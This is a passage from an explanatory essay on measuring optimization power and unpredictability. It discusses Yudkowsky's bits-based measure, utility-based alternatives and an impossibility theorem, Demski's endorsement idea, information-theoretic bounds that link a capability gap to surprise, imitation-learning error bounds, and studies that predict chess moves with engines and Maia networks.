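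A highly optimized result is also evidence that an optimizer exists, but the score doesn't directly measure the strength of that evidence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared the score to a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a result of 10 bits. A result this good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without an optimizer, but it is still evidence against one, because an optimizer would have scored at least 100.

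### Using utilities instead of rankings

Optimization power uses only the order of the outcomes, so a runner who finishes second by a hundredth of a second gets the same score as one who finishes second by a minute. MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another.

The usual way to express this is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers the option with the highest average. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility or adding 90 to each doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't change the agent's score either.

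This rules out some simple formulas. One, adapted from a 2012 proposal by Altair, divides the improvement in expected utility by the expected utility under the default. An action that raises expected utility from 10 to 15 scores 0.5. If we add 90 to every utility, the same action raises expected utility from 100 to 105 and scores 0.05.

MacDermott and Oldenziel tried setting the worst outcome's utility to zero and measuring all other utilities from there. Their formula takes the negative logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The best outcome contributes 10 of the total of 15, a share of 2/3, so it scores 0.58 bits.

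If we add a fourth outcome that can never happen, with a utility of minus one million, utilities are measured from that new minimum. The three real outcomes then contribute almost equally, so the best one's share falls to about 1/3 and its score rises to 1.58 bits. The paper rejects the formula because an impossible outcome can change the score in this way. (It describes the effect as lowering the score, but the formula raises it towards the score based on rankings.) The formula also fails on the example of the two runners. In a race of three, the runner in second place scores 0 bits however close the finish, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

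*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2021) shows another link between utilities and bits. A code for describing the state of the world can use short descriptions for states an agent wants and long ones for states it doesn't. For example, a builder's code would describe a finished house briefly and a pile of timber at length. An agent that minimizes the expected description length under such a code also maximizes its expected utility.

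The code is based on assigning each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the best code for these has description lengths of 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. The expected description length is a cross-entropy, like a predictor's average surprise, but the second distribution represents what the agent wants rather than what anyone expects. Like average surprise, it equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their KL divergence from the second distribution.

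MacDermott and Oldenziel confirm that the equivalence is exact and show that this is why it can't serve as a measure. The number of bits one action saves over another is the difference in their expected utilities. If we double the utilities to 0, 2 and 4, getting the best outcome instead of the worst saves 4 bits rather than 2, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

### Six conditions and a theorem

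The same authors then asked what a measure based on utilities could look like at all. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists six formal conditions for a score that depends on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and the utility function:

1. Small changes in any of these produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
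3. Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the score the same.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

A seventh condition, which the authors leave informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird".

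They prove that, for a finite set of outcomes, a score meets the first six conditions if and only if it is the action's expected utility under one particular version of the utility function. A continuous rule has to select this version from all the equivalent ones, and its zero must be set so that the default has an expected utility of zero. (Agents that are indifferent between all outcomes have to be left out, since no score could meet the first two conditions for them and still reward improvement elsewhere.)

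One score of this kind divides the improvement in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. In the chess example, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the random player's expected points per game are 0.075 and the program's are 0.875, so the program's score is 0.80. This score is sensible, but it only subtracts a baseline from the program's results, which Elo ratings already use.

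The theorem shows that the six conditions lead back to expected utility. The post calls this "moderately strong evidence" that no measure meeting the conditions will be interesting, so the "impossibility" in its full title is partly a judgement.

The theorem does not apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. The post gives an example in which three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its optimization power is 0.58 bits. Another produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is only 2, but its optimization power is 0.79 bits. An agent can thus raise its score by gambling on rare successes, even when the gamble lowers its own expected utility.

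The post also describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up only the sixth condition. It measures how far the default distribution must move, in KL divergence, to do at least as well on average as the agent did. An agent that changes the world a great deal for a small gain gets credit only for the smallest change that achieves the same gain.

### The best of 16 random tries

KL divergence and optimization power can differ, even though both are measured in bits and both compare what an agent achieves with a default. For example, they differ for an agent that draws 16 outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best, assuming no two outcomes are equal in value.

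Let U be the default probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Optimization power is then −ln U, measured in *nats*, units based on natural logarithms and each worth 1.44 bits. For a single random draw, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because one draw in ten lands in the top 10 percent and the same holds for any other percentage. The draw's optimization power therefore follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat.

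Keeping the best of 16 draws means keeping the largest of 16 such values, which is like waiting for the last of 16 atoms to decay. On average, the first decay takes 1/16 of a unit of time. The next takes another 1/15, since 15 atoms remain, and the last atom takes a full unit on its own. The expected optimization power is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

This sum is the 16th *harmonic number*.

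For the KL divergence, consider an outcome that beats a share V of the default outcomes. Any of the 16 draws could produce it, and the other 15 must all be worse, so the agent is 16 × V¹⁵ times as likely as the default to end up with it. The KL divergence of the agent's outcomes from the default is the average logarithm of this ratio. For the best of 16 draws, ln V averages −1/16, so the divergence is

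ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

The two results differ because optimization power measures how rare it is to do this well, while KL divergence measures how much more likely the agent made the outcome, on average. Making 16 draws can't make any outcome more than 16 times as likely, so no outcome can contribute more than 4 bits to the average. Optimization power has no such limit. If the best draw is a one-in-a-million outcome, it scores 19.9 bits, although most of that is luck.

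| Agent | KL divergence from default (bits) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one random draw | 0 | 1.44 |
| Keeps the best of 16 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| Keeps the best of 256 | 6.56 | 8.84 |
| Keeps the worst of 16 | 2.65 | 0.09 |

An agent that takes a single draw and selects nothing still has an expected optimization power of 1.44 bits. Altair notes a similar oddity, that an outcome exactly in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit, and prefers to compare two states by subtracting one score from the other. KL divergence correctly gives the single draw a score of zero. But it measures only how far the agent has shifted the outcomes, not whether they got better, so keeping the worst of 16 draws scores the same as keeping the best.

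### Where the default comes from

Altair's example of a rocket carrying samples home from a distant planet shows how much the default matters. If the default makes the samples equally likely to be anywhere in the space between the two planets, their arrival scores an enormous number of bits. Someone who knows how much fuel the rocket has could spread the probability only over the places it could reach, and the score would fall. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective choice of default, and that the choice depends on what the measurement is for.

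Even the range of answers the equipment allows can change the score. Suppose a program has to print the smallest number it can, and the default makes all numbers equally likely. It prints 0, which scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 if it has room for twenty.

A better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever the default is. But the default can change which of two agents scores higher when at least one of them produces a mixture of outcomes. Suppose one chess player always draws and another wins half of their games and loses the rest, so both average half a point per game. With the random player's results as the default, the first scores 3.32 bits and the second 2.16. If the default is instead a cautious player who wins 1 percent of games, draws 60 percent and loses 39 percent, the first scores 0.71 bits and the second 3.32.

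When an experimenter can remove the agent, MacDermott uses what happens without it as the default. To test a robot that tidies a room, the experimenter records what happens in a messy room with the robot, then sets up the same messy room again and records what happens without it. This works well for the robot, but a chess game can't continue without a player, so the experimenter has to decide who or what will make the moves instead.

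Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic difficulty. If a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can't predict any of the turns, but you expect to arrive. You could measure your friend's optimization power against a default driver who turns at random, but your actual beliefs don't give you that default. If you sample from them, the turns look random but the car still reaches the airport, because you believe your friend is taking you there. To get the default, you have to forget that your friend has a goal while keeping everything else you know about cars and roads. Demski suspects that any general method for doing this would need to find the agent first, and so would already contain a way of detecting agents.

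One reply is that people do this all the time. To judge a friend's competence, we imagine an ordinary person in the same situation and compare the results. Demski accepts that this often works, but doubts that it has a satisfying mathematical definition. This difficulty matters less for measuring unpredictability than for a theory of agency, because the experimenter already knows which player is the agent.

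Another objection, from a reader of MacDermott and Oldenziel's post, is that nothing would count as an optimizer to an observer who knows everything, because such an observer would never be surprised. MacDermott's reply again uses the robot. If you think the room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it, even if you already know that it will. If you learn more about the room and lower that probability to 1/4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

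The objection has some force, though, when the observer knows exactly what would happen to the room without the robot. That observer would give a single outcome probability 1, so anything better would score infinitely many bits and anything equal or worse would score 0. The score would show whether the robot had improved the room, but not by how much. So optimization power needs an observer who is somewhat uncertain about what would happen without the agent.

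### Easy goals and hard searches

A sensible default keeps an agent from getting a high score for a trivial goal. If an agent's goal is for the laws of physics to hold, it always succeeds, and we could list any number of imaginary outcomes in which it would have failed. Counting all of those outcomes equally would give it a huge score. With the default, it scores 0, because the laws of physics would have held anyway.

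Goals inferred after the event are harder to handle. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, so the claim that somebody wanted it is no shorter than a plain report of the flips. A comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* similarly points out that any agent can be read as trying very hard to do exactly what it is doing, and suggests allowing only simple goals. What counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the goals, though in chess the rules supply the goal.

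The measure also ignores how hard an agent had to work. In the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one critic objected that the highest score goes to exhaustive search, the "brain-dead" method of trying every possibility and keeping the best. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. If exhaustive search would take a thousand years and someone will smash the machine in one year, the machine achieves nothing and scores 0.

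Another comment in that discussion compares two problems. In the first, a program gets two numbers, x and z, and must find the y that makes x + y equal z. In the second, it gets a long logical formula and must find values for the variables that make it true. The first needs only subtraction, while no known method solves the second quickly in every case. But if we choose examples where a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, both solutions count as the same number of bits of optimization.

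Yudkowsky accepts that optimization power doesn't measure effort, and argues that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be easy for another. He reserves the word *intelligence* for "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also takes account of the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can handle. Leaving out effort matters little here, because the capability gap, like optimization power, depends on how well two agents achieve a goal rather than how hard they try.

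Armstrong's own worry was that a rare solution may be hardly any better than a common one. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan, yet only slightly more effective. One reply was that the problem itself can limit the gain. If half of all possible plans succeed 99 percent of the time, no amount of searching can improve on them much. That seems right, but it means a large difference in optimization power need not produce a large difference in results.

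### Demski's alternative

Demski proposes to avoid the artificial default by asking whether an observer would adopt the agent's choices. The idea starts with beliefs. Alice *endorses* Bob's beliefs about something if she would give it probability p on learning that Bob does. Suppose someone flips a coin and only Bob sees the result. Alice thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but if she learns that Bob is sure of heads, she becomes sure of heads too.

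Demski extends this to actions. Imagine that Alice has to choose an action in pursuit of Bob's goal, using her own beliefs and her own way of making decisions. If she would always copy Bob's choice after learning what it was, she endorses Bob as an optimizer for that goal. In symbols, let C₁ be Alice's method of choosing from a set of actions A when she has her own beliefs and Bob's goal, and let C₂ be Bob's method. Alice endorses Bob if

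C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a.

The quotation marks show that Bob's choice is a fact that Alice learns about the world.

Suppose a club player gives a move a probability of 1 percent, and then sees Deep Blue play it. The player endorses Deep Blue if they would now play that move in the same position, as we would expect here. They would not copy the same move from RandomBlue, which chose it by chance. Endorsement therefore distinguishes the two machines when the move's surprisal cannot, and it doesn't require the player to forget anything they know about either machine.

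The drawback is that endorsement is yes-or-no. To recover some idea of degree, Demski considers what Alice would do if she learned both Bob's and Carol's choices. If she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not follow Bob after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. Demski expected this comparison to rank agents consistently, but a reader found a counterexample.

In the counterexample, Alice guesses how a hidden coin landed. Yves reports the coin wrongly 25% of the time, and Zoe reports it wrongly 1% of the time. Xavier's action shows only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice follows Yves over Xavier, because Xavier's action by itself reveals nothing about the coin. She follows Zoe over Yves, because Zoe is more reliable. A transitive order would therefore put Zoe above Xavier. But when Xavier's action shows that Zoe is wrong, Alice guesses the opposite of what Zoe reported.

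Another reader objected that children are plainly agents, although an adult can do nearly everything better than they can. Demski replied that children still surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also adopt the viewpoint of someone with less time or information, for whom a simpler agent's choices are worth copying. Either way, whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's abilities as well as its own.

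### Measuring from one's own level

Yudkowsky noticed that people's informal judgements of optimization power also depend on their own abilities. People aren't impressed by a solution they can see at once, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. Because they find it without noticeable effort, an equally good one seems likely to turn up anyway. In effect, they treat what they could easily do themselves as the default and count only improvements on it.

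Yudkowsky thought this was one reason many people in 2008 believed AI had made no progress. Programs that did far better than random search seemed stupid because they still found worse solutions than the ones people considered obvious. Deep Blue's programmers might also judge it differently from its opponents. The programmers could see all its victories together as no more impressive than the work of writing the program, even though it had to search for good moves afresh in every game.

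When the default is based on the observer's own ability, optimization power is relative to a predictor, just as unpredictability is. Suppose a random player would beat a certain opponent once in 1,024 games, a club player once in four, and a grandmaster once in two. If a program beats that opponent, its win counts as 10 bits with the random player as the default, 2 bits with the club player, and 1 bit with the grandmaster.

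## Theory: what a capability gap implies about unpredictability

Vinge argues that skill implies unpredictability. Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that applies this argument to a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could also make them, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out. The converse of Vinge's claim is false, because an agent with a secret random seed can stay unpredictable without being good at anything.

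Like the Deep Blue version, the proof rules out only perfect prediction, so it shows that unpredictability is above zero but not how large it is.

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision can make and carry out that decision in time. An analyst who needs a week to work out each of Deep Blue's moves could predict a whole game from its records, but would lose on the clock playing that way. A tennis fan may know where a champion will serve but be unable to hit that serve.

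Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will produce a particular output. That limit does not depend on a capability gap, since it also applies to programs with no useful capabilities.

### From a score gap to a minimum surprise

An imitation agent such as RandomBlue lets us quantify Vinge's argument. Suppose the acting agent plays a fixed opponent, and the imitation agent plays the same opponent by drawing each move from the predictor's forecast. Let P be the probability distribution over complete games when the acting agent plays, and Q the distribution when the imitation agent plays.

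The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The opponent responds to any given position in the same way in both cases, so its moves cancel from the ratio:

log [P(game) / Q(game)] = Σ log [p(aₜ) / q(aₜ)],

where the sum runs over the agent's own moves. Averaged over the games that the acting agent plays, the left side is the excess surprise of a whole game, D(P‖Q), and the right side is the total of the excess surprises of its moves. Excess surprise therefore adds up over a game.

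Now give each game a score between 0 and 1. The difference between the two agents' expected scores is Σ [P(game) − Q(game)] × score(game). This sum is largest if every game that is likelier under P scores 1 and every other game scores 0, and it then equals the total variation distance between P and Q. So the gap in expected score can't exceed that distance. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, says that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), with D in nats. Together these give

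D ≥ 2 × (score gap)².

If the agent scores 0.99 and its imitation scores 0.50, the excess surprise is at least 2 × 0.49², or 0.48 nats. That is about 0.69 bits per game, or an average of 0.017 bits per move over 40 moves. A predictor would have about the same surprise per move if it gave a 98.8 percent chance to every move that a deterministic agent played.

The table gives the same calculation for smaller gaps. The rating leads come from the Elo formula, assuming that the opponent is exactly as strong as the imitation agent.

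| Agent's score (imitation scores 0.50) | Agent's rating lead | Minimum excess surprise per game (bits) | Per move, over 40 moves (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 191 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 382 | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 798 | 0.69 | 0.017 |

These gaps measure the agent's lead over its imitation, whereas Vinge's argument concerns the predictor's own ability. If the predictor can act on its forecasts in time, as assumed, it could always play as the imitation agent does, so its best play scores at least as well. The agent's lead over the predictor is therefore no larger than its lead over the imitation, and the same minimum applies.

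The inequality is informative only about very good predictors. No score gap can exceed 1, so the inequality allows any gap once the excess surprise reaches 2 nats per game (2.9 bits, or 0.07 bits per move). A club player with 2.5 bits of excess surprise per move would accumulate 100 bits in a game, and we could not tell from the inequality whether the opponent was a world champion or a beginner.

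### A few decisive moves

A lead of 800 rating points could produce less than a bit of surprise per game, and a simple example comes close. Suppose 39 of an agent's 40 moves are obvious, and on the remaining turn two moves look equally good but only one wins. The predictor is certain of the 39 and gives each of the two a probability of one half. The agent always wins, its imitation wins half the time, and the excess surprise is exactly 1 bit per game.

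Experiments on cheating suggest that real chess is somewhat like this. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) set two copies of the chess engine Stockfish to a rating of 1500 and let a full-strength copy, rated 3190, choose an occasional move for White. Without help, White scored 0.51 per game. One strong move at a random moment raised this only to 0.512, and five random ones raised it to 0.585. But when the helper intervened only if the gain from doing so exceeded the expected gain from waiting, one move raised the score to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. A predictor who knew the weak engine's habits perfectly would forecast the assisted player well on every turn except the one or two when the helper chose the move.

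Keren expects people to benefit less because they waste more of their advantages. After a rough correction, the estimated human score with one well-chosen move is 0.63.

Language models show a similar concentration. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a base model with versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version solved about 25 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the base model solved 8 percent. Yet at more than 98 percent of positions in that version's answers, the two models gave almost the same probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word).

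The team then let the stronger model write, but drew the token from the base model wherever the two models' predictions differed substantially. Changing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5 percent of the total, was enough to lower accuracy to the base model's level. A more heavily trained version, which solved 45 percent of the problems, required 173 changes, or 10 percent. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. Even where the predictions differed substantially, the first version's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time.

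### Surprise without a gap

A large excess surprise doesn't imply a capability gap, so the converse of the inequality fails. Suppose an agent has eight equally good moves on every turn and always plays the one that comes first in some private ordering. A predictor who knows only that the eight are equally good gives each a probability of 1/8, and has 3 bits of excess surprise per move, or 120 bits over 40 moves. The imitation agent picks among the same eight moves, so it scores exactly as well.

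Chess offers plenty of room for this. Keren recorded 100,000 games between the two unassisted engines, which had the same rating, and found that the positions after White's tenth move had an entropy of 16.6 bits. Nearly every game had reached a different position, so this is close to the maximum that 100,000 games can show. Stockfish adds randomness to its choices when playing at reduced strength, so this surprise comes from the engines' own entropy.

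So a low excess surprise can rule out a large capability gap, but a high one can't establish any gap.

### How small errors grow

Researchers in imitation learning train programs to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a copy's predictions of the expert are slightly wrong, the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

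Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy departs from the expert's choice at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The probability that the copy has departed from the expert's choice at least once by step t is at most tε. After its first departure, the copy may be in situations the expert never entered, where ε doesn't bound its error rate and every remaining step may have a cost of 1.

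This growth in errors can actually occur. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If it makes one error in 1,000 predictions when it sees the correct previous item, the expected number of errors in 100 steps is 0.1. When it has to use its own previous output instead, that number can reach 4.7, compared with the theorem's limit of 10.

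A chess game has one final score rather than a cost at every step, so the limit on the loss is smaller. If the imitation agent always plays the predictor's top guess, the probability that it departs from a deterministic agent at some point in the game is at most Tε, so it can lose at most Tε of expected score. Even so, a gap of 0.49 over 40 moves requires a mismatch on only 1.2 percent of moves, so the agreement rate (the share of moves on which the top guess is right) could be as high as 98.8 percent.

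Errors do less damage when the expert could recover from them. Ross and colleagues show that if a single mistake, followed by expert play, adds at most u to the total loss, then the copy's loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. For this bound to hold, ε must be the error rate in the situations the copy gets into. Their training method, DAgger, collects such situations by letting the copy act and asking the expert what it would have done. In chess u is often large, because even an expert may not be able to save a game after losing a queen.

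Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the length of the task from the bound by scoring the copy on its surprisal instead of its wrong guesses. For a deterministic expert, they prove that

expert's score − copy's score ≤ 4R × Σ (√P − √Q)²,

where R is the highest possible total score and the sum runs over complete records of play. The sum is the squared *Hellinger distance*, which is never larger than the excess surprise in nats. They note that the bound would be trivial with total variation distance in its place. The squared distance matters because it lets the guaranteed loss shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number n of recorded games grows.

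The proof works with whole games instead of single steps. The expert and the copy are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether we follow the expert's path or the copy's. The bound treats the whole score as lost once they disagree, so it holds however badly the copy plays afterward.

Suppose the expert is one of a million candidate players and scores range from 0 to 1. After 1,000 recorded games, the copy is guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, to score at most 0.14 less than the expert, whether the games last 40 moves or 400. Foster and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

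The result assumes that the total score has a fixed range and that the set of candidates does not grow with the length of the game, as it would if the copy learned a separate rule for every turn. If the expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The remaining assumption, *realizability*, is that the expert is among the candidates. This assumption is the most likely to fail when there is a capability gap, since none of the methods available to a club player reproduces Deep Blue. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no candidate matches the expert, training on surprisal again produces copies that get worse as the task gets longer. The guarantee therefore applies only to predictors that could match the expert if they had enough examples.

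### Predictors turned into players

Vinge's argument implies that a good enough predictor of a strong player must itself be able to play well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a predictor of a strong chess engine can play. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, about 15 billion estimates in all. They trained neural networks to predict those estimates. To play, a network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without searching through possible continuations.

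The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It was still much weaker than Stockfish, the engine it had learned from. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training data, was rated 2711. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 0.91 points per game against it.

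In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network gave many moves the same top score and could switch between different ways of winning without completing any. Small chances of a mistake then added up, as errors do in imitation learning, and it sometimes drew or lost. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions, so the network's playing-strength ratings reflect a little help from Stockfish.

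They also measured how often smaller networks picked Stockfish's choice. A network that did so in 62 percent of test positions solved 81 percent of a set of chess puzzles, while a shallower one that did so in 44 percent solved 41 percent. These agreement rates understate how well the networks had learned to judge moves, because when Stockfish rated several moves as equally good, the researchers arbitrarily chose one as the right answer and counted the others as wrong.

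Other networks have since played at a similar level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, as reaching grandmaster level this way. BT4 won all five test games against a human rated above 2100.

### Predictors that outplay their sources

A predictor can play better than the players it learned to predict. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on written records of Lichess games between players rated no higher than a fixed limit. The models were not given the board or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

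The improvement depended on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how a model turns its forecast into a move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability the forecast gives it, as an imitation agent does. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. The models outperformed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures.

Suppose a player finds the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among eight bad ones, so that each bad move has a 5 percent chance. A perfect predictor assigns each move its true probability, so it has no excess surprise. If it chooses moves by sampling from its forecast, it finds the best move 60 percent of the time, like the player, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best one every time.

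Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling moves from an exact forecast of a group's play can't beat the group's best player, provided that all the players face the same positions equally often. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, which cancels errors that differ from player to player. In their 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature to favor more probable moves raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points in an average position but by more than 5 in some, so this gain too was concentrated in a small share of moves. The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that these players' choices varied less, leaving fewer errors for the vote to cancel.

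Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the voting effect with invented facts. They trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at low temperature, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1. They also describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. If each expert writes mostly about what they know, the model can follow a lawyer on law and a cryptographer on codes. It can also sometimes combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

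These results don't contradict Vinge's argument, whose conclusion is only that a perfect predictor would play at least as well as the agent. But they mean that an imitation agent must sample its moves from the forecast. If it played the most probable move instead, it could beat an agent that the predictor had forecast perfectly.

### The score lost by substitution

The reasoning so far suggests another measure of unpredictability: the score lost when the imitation agent takes the acting agent's place,

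score lost = agent's expected score − imitation agent's expected score,

with both playing the same opponents. This is an inference from the results above, not an established measure. The closest published experiment is the Qwen team's replacement of individual tokens, which was meant to explain what reinforcement learning changes in a model.

The measure gives sensible results in cases where surprise doesn't. An agent that chooses among equally good moves loses no score by substitution, even if it causes 120 bits of excess surprise per game. An agent that plays at random also loses nothing if the predictor knows its probabilities. The score lost is negative for an agent that plays worse than the predictor expects, so the sign distinguishes unexpected blunders from unexpected strength.

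Chess programs provide a rough illustration. AlphaZero has a policy network that is trained to predict which moves the program's search will favor. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero rated 2470 with search and 1777 with the policy network alone. By the Elo formula, the full program would score about 0.98 per game against the policy network. For Leela Chess Zero, the ratings were 2858 and 2292, which correspond to a score of about 0.96.

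The score lost depends on the opponent, since both versions would beat a beginner and no score would be lost. It also depends on the predictor's effort. If a grandmaster predicts by giving every legal move the same probability, the imitation agent will play terribly, and the score lost will be large even if the real gap in ability is small. If the predictor studies the agent's old games, the score lost may fall without any change in that gap.

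As the RandomBlue example showed, small probabilities on losing moves also add up over a game. Leaving 1 percent on them adds only 0.014 bits of surprise per turn, but gives the imitation agent a one-in-three chance of playing at least one losing move in 40 turns. An experimenter could instead have the imitation agent play a single turn and let the original agent finish the game. Repeating this for each turn would identify the moves on which the predictor's errors most reduce the chance of winning.

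## Recorded games: agreement and surprise in chess and Go

Chess and Go are well suited to studying unpredictability. On each turn, a player chooses from a finite list of legal moves in a position that everyone can see. Game records preserve both the position and the choice, so a predictor can be given the same decision the player faced. Ratings are based only on results, not on whether anyone predicted the moves, so they provide a separate measure of ability.

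Most positions in recorded games occur only once, so researchers can seldom estimate the player's own move probabilities. Without them, researchers can compute the agreement rate and cross-entropy but not excess surprise.

### Predicting human chess moves

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs pick the move that a person actually played. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by rating, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same group. They drew 10,000 games from each group, leaving out the fastest formats. They dropped each player's first five moves because people memorise openings, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock because these can be close to random. About 500,000 positions remained in each group. A typical position has 20 or more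 legal moves, so random guesses would match the player about 5 percent of the time or less.

The researchers first tested 15 versions of Stockfish, which searched between 1 and 15 turns ahead. Chess websites use limits like these to give weaker players a beatable opponent, but the weakest versions weren't the best match for the weakest players. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the version that searched furthest ahead had the highest accuracy, at 41 percent. Accuracy didn't always increase with strength, however. The version that looked 1 turn ahead did better than the one that looked 5 turns ahead, and those at depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy although they differ considerably in strength.

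Among versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training, the strongest matched human moves 46 percent of the time. A middling version matched 40 percent, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Its agreement rate stayed the same even though the capability gap between it and the players varied.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns to predict human moves rather than to win. They trained nine Maia networks, each on 12 million games from one rating group. The networks don't search ahead, because searching made their predictions worse. Each network was most accurate on players rated close to those it had learned from, with peak accuracies of roughly 51 to 53 percent.

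Since each Maia network is trained on players at one level, it gives a rough idea of how well a predictor who knew only those players' habits would predict stronger players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the original networks on three broader groups. The network trained on 1100-rated players matched 51.5 percent of moves by players rated below 1600, 49.1 percent by those between 1600 and 2000, and 45.9 percent by those above 2000, as we would expect from Vinge's argument. But the network trained on 1900-rated players was less accurate on weaker players, matching 53.2 percent of moves in the strongest group and 48.5 percent in the weakest. Agreement dropped with distance from the training level in either direction, so we could not tell from a low rate whether a player was better or worse than the people the predictor had studied.

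The 1100 network also differs from a person rated 1100. It was trained on far more games than anyone could play, and it predicts the move that most players at that level would choose, though an individual player may choose another.

### When programs disagree with each other

The programs in the 2020 study all predicted moves for the same positions, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues could also count how often any two programs chose the same move. The table gives the results for the strongest Leela version and for Stockfish at depth 15. The numbers after "Leela" are ratings that the Leela project uses to rank its own versions, and they aren't comparable with the human ratings after "Maia".

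| Program | Agreement with Leela 3200 (%) | Agreement with Stockfish at depth 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 2700 | 62 | 40 |
| Leela 2200 | 48 | 35 |
| Leela 1600 | 36 | 28 |
| Leela 1000 | 28 | 23 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 47 | – |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 47 | 69 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 41 | 47 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 47 | 45 |
| Maia 1900 | 63 | 46 |
| Maia 1100 | 57 | 42 |

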